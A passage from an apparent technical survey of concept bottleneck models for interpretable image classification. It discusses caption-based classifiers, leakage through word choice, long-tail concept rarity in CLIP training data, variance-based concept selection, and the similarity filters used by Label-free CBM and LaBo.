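The first term rewards sentences that help identify the class, and the second keeps them readable. During training, the captions for one photograph of a California gull first described a seagull standing by the water and later a seagull with a yellow beak, which is more useful for identifying the class.

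In the main version, however, the classifier also receives the image features, much like the side channel in the hybrid post-hoc CBM. The results without the second term show how much this matters. The model wrote gibberish, such as a long row of 2s for a yellow-bellied flycatcher and the word "when" repeated for a lynx, but its ImageNet accuracy was still 66.58%, compared with 67.83% for the model that writes proper sentences.

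Yamaguchi and Nishida also replaced the trained model's sentences with other text. On bird images, accuracy fell from 80.99% to 44.42% with random words and rose to 82.21% with descriptions written by people. They conclude that the text reliably explains the prediction. The drop shows that the text matters, but random words contain no information about the bird, and guessing among 200 species would give 0.5% accuracy. The 44.42% must therefore come from the image features, and a reader of the sentence can't tell how much those features contributed to a given prediction.

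The obvious remedy is to withhold the image features. With BLIP, a fairly small captioner, withholding them cut ImageNet accuracy from 67.83% to 18.26%. With versions of LLaVA, a much larger vision-language model, the gap nearly closed, and the best pair of results was 73.73% from text alone and 74.42% with the features. The accuracy of a text bottleneck therefore depends heavily on how well the captioner describes images. Because the captioner is still trained on the classification error, it may learn to produce words that help the classifier even if they describe the image poorly.

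### Classifying from captions alone

Caption Bottleneck Models also remove that incentive. Cagliyan and colleagues train only the text classifier and leave the captioner unchanged. For most datasets, the captioner is a small version of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model. It writes five captions per image, each with a different amount of randomness, so that they vary in wording and in the details they mention. For ImageNet, Cagliyan and colleagues use a larger version and three captions per image.

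The prompt lists properties to describe, such as colour, shape, pattern and parts, and discourages naming the object. A program then replaces any class name or broader group name remaining in the captions with a neutral phrase such as "the object". RoBERTa, a pretrained language network, learns to predict the class from a single caption. At test time, the model averages the class scores over all of an image's captions.

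To find out which phrases matter, Cagliyan and colleagues erase them one at a time from the captions of correctly classified training images. If z is the score of the correct class, then

importance = max(0, z with the phrase − z without it)

If erasing "bright red bill" lowers the cardinal's score from 6.0 to 4.5, the phrase's importance is 1.5. Grouping similar phrases within each class and adding up their importance gives a ranked list of concepts for the class. Erasing one phrase at a time can underrate a property that the caption mentions twice, because the other mention remains.

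Accuracy was 76.92% on CUB, 73.90% on ImageNet, 96.42% on CIFAR-10 and 81.14% on CIFAR-100. HybridCBM, which uses image features, reached 84.25% on CUB and 83.67% on ImageNet. The models differ in many ways, but identifying 77% of bird photographs from descriptions with the names removed is still impressive.

The caption model is weak on a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower, where it reached 84.23% and HybridCBM reached 99.23%. The captions probably leave out details of the petals or leaves that separate similar flowers. As with the terns, the classifier can't use details missing from its input. A user can't add the missing concept to the vocabulary, but could write it into the caption.

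Cagliyan and colleagues tested such additions on the 20 classes that each model most often got wrong. For each image, they inserted the highest-ranked phrase for its correct class into the captions and ran the same classifier again.

| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3 | 75.2 |
| CUB | 41.7 | 55.5 |

They present this as evidence that the phrases drive the predictions. But the test inserts a phrase that belongs to the correct class, and the phrase ranks first because it raised that class's score in training. Nobody checked whether the photograph showed the property. The test therefore gives the classifier a strong hint about the answer, so some gain was almost certain. Koh and colleagues also supplied correct information in their tests, but they used recorded properties of the bird or knee, including those that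 several classes share. A fairer test would have a person who doesn't know the class look at the photo and correct the caption.

The discovered phrases seem to suit their classes. GPT-3.5 judged 92% of them to be associated with the right bird species, compared with 86% of the concepts in VLG-CBM and 46% in HybridCBM. However, a phrase can be associated with a species without being visible in a particular photograph. When Cagliyan and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's concept list with their phrases, keeping the number of effective concepts at five, accuracy on birds rose only slightly, from 75.79% to 76.25%.

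The caption model has two other drawbacks. Its classifier, RoBERTa, is a large network, so a reader can see the words it received but can't trace the predicted class to a short weighted sum of them. The importance scores only partly make up for that. The model also explains only its own predictions. Cagliyan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be attached to an existing classifier to explain how that classifier works, which Schrodi and colleagues' method is designed to do.

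### Whether captions can leak

Cagliyan and colleagues call their design "leakage-free by construction" because the classifier receives only words and its training cannot change how the captioner writes. The design does rule out leakage through small differences between concept scores, and the captioner was never trained to help the classifier.

But word choice can also reveal the class. Suppose the captioner recognises two species with equally red bills, as a model trained on large amounts of web text and pictures may well do. It could call one bill "red" and the other "coral-red" because bird guides usually describe them that way. The classifier can then tell the species apart by the adjective, and the explanation will attribute the decision to a colour difference that doesn't exist. This is leakage under Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, since the wording reveals more about the class than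 the true colour does.

The captioner may also describe features typical of the species instead of what the photograph shows. If a leaf hides the bird's belly, it may still generate "yellow belly" after recognising the species from the head. Removing class names doesn't help with either problem, because the descriptions based on the captioner's classification remain. A list of forbidden names may also miss less direct clues, such as a nickname or a remark about where the species lives.

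So the claim holds for information that bypasses the words, but not for information hidden in the choice of words. How much the second kind contributes is an open question. Researchers could measure it on birds, and the human-written descriptions that Yamaguchi and Nishida used would be a good starting point. If a text classifier did much better on machine captions than on accurate human ones, the difference would have to come from either leakage or visible details that people leave out. Checking the captions against the photographs would help to separate the two.

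## The long tail: why most concepts are rare and hard to use

Experts, language models, users and captioners can all easily write "coral-red bill", but the phrase is useful only if a network can recognise what it describes. Most things people can name are rare in the data that networks learn from. Researchers call this the long tail, but they use the term for three different measurements: how often a concept occurs in the web data used to train CLIP and similar models, how often it occurs in the task's images, and how much its score varies across those images.

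The three can differ. "Feather" is a common word on the web, and nearly every photograph in CUB shows feathers, so a good feather detector's score would hardly vary across the dataset. "Blue whitish veil" is presumably very rare on the web, but a fair share of the lesions in a dermatology collection may have one.

### How often CLIP has seen a concept

In *Unified Contrastive Learning in Image-Text-Label Space*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) counted the noun phrases in the captions of GCC-12M, a set of 12 million captioned images from the web. The most frequent, "view", appears 185,363 times. The 10,000th most frequent, "candle holder", appears 501 times, and about 574,000 other concepts appear 501 times or fewer.

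Counting words counts concepts only roughly, because a caption may contain a synonym or use the same word in another sense. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore asked a language model for synonyms of each concept and searched the captions for all of them. They then used a second language model to discard captions that used the word in another sense, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". They applied this method to LAION-400M and the larger LAION-2B, two public collections used to train open versions of CLIP, and compared the counts with the models' accuracy. The table shows the percentage of images the models classified correctly using only class names, for the rarest fifth of the classes and for the rest.

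| Training data | ImageNet, rarest fifth | ImageNet, other classes | Nine datasets, rarest fifth | Nine datasets, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 55.2 | 64.8 | 52.5 | 65.7 |
| LAION-2B | 61.0 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 68.6 |

More data narrowed the gap, but most of it remained. Accuracy on some classes is also far below the averages. CLIP's accuracy is below 10% for more than ten ImageNet classes, including the night snake.

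Balancing the data is difficult. The training set for MetaCLIP, a later model of the same type, was built from 500,000 search phrases, with at most 20,000 images for each. Parashar and colleagues found that over half of the phrases, including "poke bonnet", still had fewer than 50 images, probably because the web has few pictures that match them.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how accuracy depends on frequency. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted them in both captions and images, using an automatic tagger for the images. Over two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies. Across models and training sets, accuracy followed roughly

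accuracy = a + b × log(number of examples)

where a and b are constants for a given model and task. If ten times as many examples add 8 points, going from 500 to 5,000 examples adds 8 points, and the next 8 points require 50,000. The pattern remained after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and it also appeared in models trained only on synthetic pictures. Changing to another web collection would not help much, since concept frequencies in the four they compared had correlations between 0.63 and 0.97.

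These results are correlations, and rare things might simply be harder to recognise. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) tests the effect of the data more directly by comparing models trained with and without images of certain concepts. The models trained without those images were much worse at detecting the concepts.

Most of the counts are for objects, but many concept lists consist of attributes, and the basic attributes are common. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION's captions. Colours also look much the same on different objects, so a model can recognise an unusual combination from its common parts. "Red bill" may therefore work well even if few captions contain the phrase. "Blue whitish veil" is less likely to work well because, although its words are common, it refers to a specific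 structure that dermatologists learn to see.

Sometimes a concept is common but the name chosen for it is rare. "ATM" is ten times as frequent in LAION as "cash machine", and Parashar and colleagues found that using the most frequent synonym for each class raised accuracy on a set of flower photographs from 68.0% to 76.6%. They replaced only class names, but anyone writing a concept list for CLIP could choose the most frequent synonyms with almost no effort.

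### Whether newer models still show the effect

To test the tail directly, Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports that these concepts appear about 1,096 times each on average in LAION-400M, and that roughly 140 of them appear fewer than 1,000 times. All 40 CLIP models did worse on these photographs than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, although the gap seemed to narrow with model size.

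Much larger training sets also help. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found that scores on common Western-centric benchmarks hardly improve any more at 100 billion examples, while scores on tests of cultural diversity still do. They attribute these continued gains to better coverage of rare concepts. They also warn that the usual practice of filtering web data for quality, for instance by keeping the pairs that CLIP scores highly, may remove some of that diversity, which would make more concepts rare.

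Models that answer questions about images still have trouble with rare objects, as Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tests LLaVA on true-or-false questions about kinds of bird. LLaVA was right nearly 90% of the time for some kinds and about 30% for others. After further training on data in which every kind appeared equally often, it did well on all of them, so the kinds it had struggled with were not inherently difficult. LLaVA's original image training data contained almost none of these birds, common or rare, so the paper attributes much of the unevenness to the language model on which LLaVA is built.

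The same benchmark compares the models' answers to multiple-choice questions with a linear probe on their image features.

| Model | Skin conditions, answers | Skin conditions, probe | Remote sensing, answers | Remote sensing, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 41.8 | 81.3 | 60.3 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 66.5 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 96.0 |

The features separate the classes well, but the models often can't match them to the right words. In Qwen3-VL, the newer model, this gap is much smaller on skin conditions but still large on remote-sensing images. A concept model that scores phrases has the same weakness, because its features may represent a rare finding clearly while the embedding of its phrase points in a different direction. A sparse autoencoder could then discover the finding but give it the wrong name.

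### How often a concept occurs in the task's images

A detector that learns from labelled images doesn't depend on web captions, but it needs enough positive examples. Most object names have few in Visual Genome, a set of about 108,000 photographs in which crowdworkers named the objects and their attributes. Rosenfeld and Ullman (2016), in *Action Classification via Concepts and Attributes*, merged plurals and other trivial variants and were left with 66,390 object names. Only 6,063 of them, about 9%, appear in at least ten images. Attributes such as "small" were counted regardless of the object they describe, and 1,740 of them appear in at least ten images.

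Combinations have a much longer tail. "Small" may occur in thousands of photographs and "small dog" in far fewer. This matters because the most useful concepts for telling similar classes apart are usually combinations, like "red bill". Rosenfeld and Ullman trained detectors for the concepts and used the scores to recognise 40 human actions, such as fishing or phoning. With their best features, objects gave 81.3% accuracy, attributes 81.1% and object–attribute pairs only 34.7%. (The last figure needs some caution, because they print identical results for the pairs on a second dataset, which is probably a copying error.)

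They also compared each concept's frequency with the size of its weights in the action classifier. Very common and very rare concepts both had small weights. Common ones, such as "man" and "sky", hardly distinguish one action from another, and rare ones are hard to learn. When the classifier could use only a few concepts, choosing those related in meaning to the actions worked better than choosing the most frequent ones.

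### The Concept Selection Model

The third measurement needs no labels. In *Understanding Multimodal Deep Neural Networks*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), from the group behind Res-CBM, used CLIP to score 13,933 nouns and adjectives from Visual Genome on the training images of eight datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and the five parts of LAD). They then computed the variance of each concept's scores within each dataset. About 1,000 concepts had a variance above 0.3, and about 4,000 had a variance above 0.2. Shang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model relies on only a small fraction of the available concepts.

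Their Concept Selection Model builds on this in two stages. The first stage picks the concept whose scores have the highest variance, subtracts its direction from the features of every image, recomputes the variances and repeats until it has 1,000 concepts. The subtraction keeps synonyms off the list. Suppose the features have two independent dimensions, with variance 4 along the first and 1 along the second, and CLIP places "dog" at (1, 0), "puppy" at (0.8, 0.6) and "grass" at (0, 1). The variances of their scores are 4, 2.92 and 1, so the model picks "dog" first. Removing the "dog" direction leaves "puppy" with a variance of 0.36 and "grass" with 1, so the model picks "grass" second.

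The second stage uses the class labels to train a linear classifier on the 1,000 concepts, along with an importance weight between 0 and 1 for each concept. It then keeps the concepts with the highest weights and trains a new classifier on those alone. Accuracy rose steeply with the first few concepts and levelled off at around two per class, so Shang and colleagues used 20 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

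They compared the result with the same number of random concepts, with concepts people had chosen for LAD, and with concepts related to the class names in ConceptNet. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Random | Human-chosen | ConceptNet | Concept Selection Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.1 | 72.1 | – | 87.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.0 | 83.2 | – | 84.2 | 85.1 |
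| Animals | 98.2 | 88.7 | 96.6 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| Electronics | 94.0 | 82.7 | 90.5 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| Food | 88.2 | 70.7 | 77.5 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Hairstyles | 51.8 | 24.8 | 21.5 | 12.7 | 40.8 |
| Vehicles | 93.0 | 81.0 | 89.3 | 91.7 | 91.3 |

The selected concepts came within three points of the linear probe on average and beat the human-chosen ones on all five parts of LAD. Shang and colleagues take the weaker results of the human-chosen concepts as a sign that the model reasons differently from people. The gap may also reflect how the concepts were chosen, since the selection used CLIP's scores and the class labels, while people did not know which concepts CLIP scores well.

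In a study with 20 participants, the selected concepts also made sense to people. Participants saw an image and four concepts, one of which was among the five with the highest scores. They picked that concept 69.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% when the model used random concepts. Finding errors was harder. When participants chose which of four concepts they thought had misled the model, setting that concept's score to zero corrected the prediction in 33% of cases.

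### Why low variance does not mean useless

The method works well, but the inference behind it is weak. Shang and colleagues measured the variances before any classifier existed, so the variances can't show which concepts a classifier relies on. They may not even show which concepts are rare or useful.

Take a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0) and occurs in a share p of the images. Its variance is

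variance = p(1 − p)

With 100 equally common classes, a concept that occurs in every image of one class and nowhere else identifies that class perfectly, but it has p = 0.01 and a variance of only 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A background feature that occurs in half the images of every class has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and carries no information about the class. Ranking by variance therefore puts the background feature ahead, with about 25 times the variance.

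Shang and colleagues score a concept by the length of an image's CLIP features along the concept's direction. This length has no fixed range, so their variance threshold of 0.3 can't be compared with the variance of a yes-or-no concept, which is at most 0.25. Rare concepts still tend to have low variance, however, because a score that rises on only a few images adds little variance unless it rises a great deal.

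A concept can have high variance without being present in the images. Among the concepts selected for the animal photographs, "mermaid" has one of the five highest variances. The photographs presumably contain no mermaids, and the score probably separates sea creatures from land animals.

The table contains evidence against the claim that only a few concepts matter. A random draw of 200 from the 13,933 concepts should include only about 14 of the 1,000 with the highest variance, and about 140 with a variance below 0.2. Yet on CIFAR-100 such a list reached 83.2%, within two points of the selected list. Low-variance concepts must therefore carry a lot of information about the classes, at least in lists of 200. With only 20 concepts, on CIFAR-10, the selected and random lists differed by 25 points. Even there, the short list's success is less surprising because the selected concepts include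 "frog" and "airplane", which are names of CIFAR-10 classes. Many other methods delete such phrases with similarity filters, which can also remove rare concepts.

Which concepts have high variance depends heavily on the task. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which both contain everyday objects, share 646 of their top 1,000 concepts. The animal and electronics photographs share only 64, slightly fewer than the 72 expected by chance. Variance also has a much flatter tail than concept frequency in web captions. It falls only from about 0.3 at the 1,000th concept to about 0.2 at the 4,000th, whereas "view" appears 370 times as often as "candle holder" in the captions.

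A better first stage would measure how much of a concept's variance lies between classes rather than within them. The perfect marker would score 100% and the background feature 0%. This requires labels, which the second stage already uses. The second stage can reject a background feature, but it can't recover a marker that the first stage has discarded.

### What rarity does to a detector and its explanations

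Even a good detector is unreliable for a rare concept. Suppose a concept occurs in one image in 1,000, and its detector finds 90% of the true cases and wrongly reports the concept in 1% of the other images. In 100,000 images, the detector finds 90 of the 100 that show the concept but also reports it in 999 that don't. Only 90 of its 1,089 reports, about one in twelve, are correct. If the concept occurred in half the images, about 99% of the reports would be correct at the same error rates.

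Overall accuracy hides poor detection of rare concepts, since a detector that never reports a concept found in 0.1% of images is still right 99.9% of the time. A developer has to look at precision and recall for each concept, but the test set may contain too few positive examples of a rare concept to measure either.

The final layer adds a second obstacle. A sparse layer keeps a concept's weight only if the weight reduces the total classification error by more than the penalty it adds. The penalty is the same for every concept, but a rare concept can reduce the error on only a few images. Training therefore tends to set a rare concept's weight to zero, even if the concept determines the class whenever it occurs. The exception is a concept that is the only way to recognise a whole class.

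Both effects are worst for unusual images, where a user most needs an explanation. For example, Koh and colleagues dropped cysts from their list of x-ray concepts because cysts were too rare. Keeping them would help only if the model detected cysts reliably and gave them a nonzero weight. Otherwise the explanation would still omit cysts or, worse, include them for healthy knees.

### Sharing evidence between classes

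A concept can be common overall and still rare within one class, as Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*. They define the coverage of a class–concept pair as the share of the class's training images that show the concept. In CUB, 67.2% of the pairs have a coverage below 0.05, and 53.9% have a coverage of zero. The share of pairs below 0.05 is 26.9% in CelebA, with blond hair as the class to predict, and 33.9% in Derm7pt, a set of skin lesions with expert labels. Ahammed and colleagues acknowledge that many of the empty pairs in CUB are no cause for concern, because they are combinations that don't occur in nature, such as a cardinal with a blue belly.

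Their model, SemCovNet, produces a vector for each concept in each image. During training, it pulls this vector towards a target for the image's class:

target = (1 − α) × shared estimate + α × average for this pair

The shared estimate adds up one learned vector for all pairs, one for the class and one for the concept. The weight α depends on the number n of images that show the pair:

α = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

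Here σ² measures how much a concept's vectors differ from image to image, and τ² measures how far the true averages of individual pairs lie from the shared estimate. If σ² = 10 and τ² = 1, α is 0.9 for a pair with 90 images, so its target comes mostly from its own average. With one image, α is 0.09. With no images, α is 0, and the target comes entirely from what the model has learned about the class and the concept elsewhere.

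Ahammed and colleagues tested it on these three datasets, on Waterbirds (birds on land and water backgrounds) and on MILK10k, another skin-lesion dataset. The table gives the F1 score for recognising concepts in the quarter of pairs with the lowest coverage, both with and without the shared targets. The concept labels are the same in both cases.

| Dataset | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
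| CelebA | 0.441 | 0.463 |
| CUB | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Derm7pt | 0.562 | 0.573 |
| MILK10k | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The gains are small. On CelebA, the score without sharing varied by about 0.10 between training runs, far more than the improvement. Scores on CUB are close to zero, presumably because the pairs in the lowest quarter hardly ever occur. On Derm7pt, the gap between the best- and worst-covered quarters shrank from 0.090 to 0.055, but about two-thirds of that reduction came from the best-covered pairs getting worse. The classifier also receives ordinary image features through a side channel, so its class accuracy shows little about the concepts.

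Ahammed and colleagues also tested whether low coverage causes poor recognition. For 24 class-concept pairs in CUB, they removed more and more of the training evidence while leaving the class and the concept in place elsewhere. SemCovNet scored 0.679 with all the evidence and 0.682 with none. They interpret this as robustness, but the same model without sharing also changed little, falling from 0.675 to 0.665, and the difference between the two models with no evidence could be due to chance.

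Coverage within a class probably matters less than they suppose, because a detector can learn "black wing" from other species and recognise it on a bird whose black wings it never saw in training. This sharing across classes helps with concepts that are common somewhere in the data. It helps much less with a concept that is rare in every class, because its vector still has to be learned from the few images that show it.

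## What similarity filters remove

Methods that get their concepts from a language model usually delete many of the candidate phrases before training the classifier, mostly by comparing the phrases with one another and with the class names. Label-free CBM, by Oikarinen and colleagues, established this approach, and later work has copied its thresholds.

### Label-free CBM's five filters

Oikarinen and colleagues showed what each filter does by following a list of 177 phrases that GPT-3 generated for CIFAR-10, a dataset whose ten classes are common animals and vehicles.

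The length filter runs first and deletes phrases longer than 30 characters, to keep concepts simple and easy to display. It removed three phrases, including "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)".

The class-name filter then deletes any phrase whose similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85. Without it, an explanation could cite "cat" as the reason an image was classified as a cat. The similarity score combines cosines from CLIP's text encoder and an ordinary sentence encoder, without using images. This filter removed ten phrases. Most restated a class, such as "a car" for "automobile", but the filter also removed "animal" because it was too similar to "dog". Six of the ten classes are animals, and one of the GPT-3 prompts asks for such broader categories.

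Next, the duplicate filter deletes any phrase whose similarity to one already kept exceeds 0.9, which avoids wasted computation and confusing explanations. It removed another ten phrases, including "the ocean" and "4 wheels", because they were too close to "the sea" and "four wheels".

The CLIP-response filter is meant to remove concepts that the training images don't show, because a unit can't learn those properly. It averages a concept's five highest CLIP scores and deletes the concept if the average is too low. The cut-off is 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for Places365 and ImageNet. The cut-off varies because CIFAR's tiny images get low CLIP scores and because larger datasets tend to have higher top scores. The filter deleted seven phrases, including "legs" and "passengers".

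The unit-match filter runs after the concept units have been trained to imitate CLIP. It compares each unit's output with CLIP's scores on held-out images, using the same cubed cosine as in training, and deletes the concept if the similarity is below 0.45. This is meant to keep only units that represent the concepts they are named after. The filter removed five more concepts, including "a bed" and "a wheel", leaving 142.

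The two filters removed "legs" and "a wheel" from the concept list, even though the dataset is full of horses and trucks that clearly show both. The filters must therefore be responding to how CLIP scores the words. "Four wheels" stayed on the list and became one of the most important concepts for cars.

Oikarinen and colleagues chose the thresholds by trial and error, looking for the most useful explanations. The 142 concepts come from a newly generated list. Their main models use 128 concepts for CIFAR-10, 824 for CIFAR-100, 211 for CUB, 2,202 for Places365 and 4,505 for ImageNet.

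### Many deletions, little change in accuracy

They also trained models with one filter switched off at a time.

| Filter switched off | CIFAR-10 concepts | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | ImageNet concepts | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142 | 86.26 | 4,380 | 71.89 |
| Length | 146 | 86.55 | 5,347 | 71.88 |
| Class name | 148 | 86.74 | 4,671 | 71.93 |
| Duplicate | 151 | 86.42 | 6,515 | 70.90 |
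| CLIP response | 147 | 86.41 | 4,478 | 71.92 |
| Unit match | 147 | 86.33 | 4,462 | 71.88 |
| All five | 177 | 86.56 | 9,087 | – |

On ImageNet, the duplicate filter removes the most concepts. Switching it off brings back 2,135, while switching off either the CLIP-response or the unit-match filter brings back fewer than 100. Without the duplicate filter, Oikarinen and colleagues could not make the final layer as sparse as usual, and they suspect that the large number of concepts led the solver to a worse solution. With all five filters off, they ran out of memory.

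The filters remove a larger share of phrases when there are more classes, probably because there are more class names and kept phrases that each new phrase can be too similar to. They removed 20% of the phrases for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 52% for ImageNet's thousand. When Shi and colleagues applied the length, class-name and duplicate filters to CIFAR-100 with the same thresholds, the average number of concepts per class fell by about a third, from 26.42 to 17.49.

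Oikarinen and colleagues expected the filters to lower accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10, switching off the class-name filter raised accuracy the most, by about half a point, which makes sense because a class name is an excellent predictor of its class. But stable accuracy is weak evidence that the filters work well, just as it is weak evidence that a concept list is good.

The ablation also left out birds, where losing a distinction should lower accuracy most. Shi and colleagues provide an indirect check. They shortened concept lists that had already passed the text filters, then retrained their model. On ImageNet, cutting 4,751 concepts to 3,000 lowered accuracy by less than one point. On CUB, randomly cutting only 70 of 370 concepts lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.4%. Cutting the concepts with the weakest average link to the class names instead lowered it to 70.7%. A concept that matters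 for only one or two species has a low average, so this ranking tends to discard it. After this cut, about 11% of the bird photographs had no positive concept left, compared with 6% after the random cut.

### Why duplicates do harm

The argument for filtering is that it improves the explanations. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model without filters, its three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to the concepts "cars", "car" and "a car". With filters, the largest belonged to four wheels and a steering wheel.

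Duplicates also split a weight between them. In the earlier example of the goldfinch in evening light, "red bill" had a weight of 3 for the cardinal and −2 for the goldfinch. If the list also contains "a red bill" and "red beak", and all three get the same score, training can divide the 3 and the −2 among them, because only the sum of their weights affects the prediction. The main sparsity penalty is the same for every division into parts with the same sign, but Label-free CBM's penalty has a small second term that is smallest when the parts are equal. Each phrase therefore ends up with a weight of 1 for the cardinal and −2/3 for the goldfinch.

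"Red bill" now looks a third as important as the property really is. A birdwatcher who sets its score to 0 removes only a third of the error, because the scores for the other two phrases still indicate a red bill. The goldfinch's probability rises from 25% to 60%, instead of 97%.

### The order of the list

The duplicate filter compares each phrase only with those already kept, so the result depends on which phrase comes first. Take three phrases with invented similarities:

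- A, "orange bill", and B, "orange-red bill": 0.93
- B, "orange-red bill", and C, "red bill": 0.93
- A, "orange bill", and C, "red bill": 0.86

If the filter processes the concepts in the order A, B, C, it keeps A, deletes B for being too close to A, and keeps C because its similarity to A, 0.86, is below the threshold. With the two remaining concepts, the model can still distinguish an orange bill from a red one. In the order B, A, C, the filter keeps B and deletes the other two, so species with orange bills and species with red bills share a single concept.

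The rule does not favour the more useful phrase. Since GPT-3's answers vary between runs, one version of a model may include a distinction that the next version lacks.

### Similar wording and similar images

Even with the best possible order, text similarity is a poor guide to which concepts a classifier needs. Changing one word in a phrase usually moves its vector only a little, but that word may distinguish two classes. On the CIFAR-10 list, the filter removed "a large boxy body" and "a large, muscular body" because they were too close to "a large body". "Boxy" presumably described trucks and "muscular" horses, while "a large body" fits both.

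CIFAR-10 has plenty of other concepts for telling a horse from a truck, but there are far fewer for telling similar bird species apart. If the black tip of the bill is all that separates common terns from Arctic terns, and the filter removes "red bill with a black tip" as a duplicate of "red bill", the model can separate the two species only through leakage.

The filter can also keep phrases that are redundant in practice. "Flat bill" and "a lake" mean different things, so both would pass. But if every flat-billed bird in the training set is on a lake, the scores for the two phrases will rise and fall together, and the final layer can split a weight between them much as it does between "car" and "cars".

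### How the image-based filters treat rare concepts

The CLIP-response filter averages only a concept's five highest image scores, so a concept can be rare in the dataset and still pass. Suppose CLIP scores a bird photograph at 0.30 if it shows a certain property, and the highest scores among the other photographs are 0.24. If only one photograph shows the property, the average is (0.30 + 4 × 0.24) / 5 = 0.252, which is below CUB's cut-off of 0.26, so the filter deletes the concept. A second photograph with the property raises the average to 0.264, and the concept passes.

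The same filter is much more likely to remove concepts that were rare in CLIP's training data. If a term was so rare that CLIP scores even clear examples at 0.25, the filter removes the concept no matter how many images show it. Specialist terms such as "blue whitish veil" are at risk for this reason. Oikarinen and colleagues themselves recommend methods that use human concept labels, where these exist, for specialised data such as medical images.

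With the unit-match filter, rarity in the dataset matters a great deal. Take the detector from the long-tail example, with its 90% hit rate and 1% false alarms, and treat CLIP's scores as correct yes-or-no labels. If half the images show the concept, the cubed cosine is about 0.88, and the concept passes easily. If one image in 1,000 shows it, cubing makes nearly everything depend on the few images where the label or the unit is active. With 90 correct reports out of 1,089, and 100 images that show the concept, the similarity is roughly

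90 / √(100 × 1,089) ≈ 0.27

The filter deletes the concept even though the unit's error rates haven't changed. This is defensible, since most of the unit's detections would be wrong. But when an explanation doesn't mention the concept, a user can't tell whether it is missing from the image or from the concept list.

Neither filter reliably catches phrases about things that no photograph can show, such as the "loud, rasping voice" that survived on the bird list.

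### Selecting phrases instead of deleting them

LaBo has no similarity threshold. Yang and colleagues instead choose a fixed number of phrases per class, 50 by default, that together maximise

α × (sum of discriminability) + β × (coverage)

where α and β set the balance between the two. To get a phrase's discriminability, they average its CLIP scores over each class's training images and divide by the total, so that each class y has a share s_y and the shares add up to 1. Then

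discriminability = Σ s_y log s_y

This score is 0 when one class has the whole share and lowest when all classes have equal shares. Coverage is the sum of the cosine similarities between each candidate phrase for the class and the chosen phrase most similar to it.

Coverage alone would pick "orange-red bill" first from the three bill phrases, whatever their order in the list, because its total is 0.93 + 1 + 0.93 = 2.86, compared with 2.79 for each of the others. A second bill phrase would add only 0.07, so it would be selected only if no other candidate added more. Because of these diminishing returns, picking one phrase at a time is guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the best possible selection.

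LaBo's selection method helped most when training images were scarce. With one image per class, it averaged 63.0% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 59.2% for randomly chosen phrases. Choosing the phrases that best matched the class's images gave only 54.6%, perhaps because many of them had nearly the same meaning. With all the training images, LaBo's method beat random choice by less than a percentage point.

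LaBo's phrase selection also made CLIP's matches less accurate on average. Yang and colleagues showed annotators the ten images that CLIP scored highest for each phrase. Averaged over the datasets, annotators thought the phrase fitted 14.1% of the images when LaBo selected the phrases and 22.5% when they were chosen at random. On ImageNet, however, selection helped. Yang and colleagues suggest that the selected phrases are more specific and therefore harder for CLIP to match. If so, selecting for distinctiveness pushes the vocabulary towards the long tail, where CLIP is weakest.

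*Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) adds a third term to LaBo's objective to favour phrases about visible things. This term is the standard deviation of a phrase's CLIP scores over a set of unlabelled images. On a dataset of seven kinds of skin lesion, "dark brown or black mole with irregular borders" was among the phrases that scored highest on this term, and "may not become apparent for years" among those that scored lowest.

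With one training image per class, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 53.2%. Much of that gain may be due to chance, because the improved model reached only 45.4% with two images per class. With all the training images, the difference was 0.2 points. The method worked about as well when Kim and colleagues computed the deviations on everyday photographs instead of images of lesions, so the score may reflect how visual the wording is more than what lesions look like. The score also has the same bias against rare concepts as the variance ranking in the Concept Selection Model.

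### Comparing concepts by their behaviour on images

In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025) use a language-model agent to revise the concept list based on how a classifier scores its concepts. GPT-4o proposes concepts, and the classifier learns from a small set of representative images. The classifier scores each concept separately for every class, and the agent averages these scores over held-out images. A concept is active for a class if its average score exceeds 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

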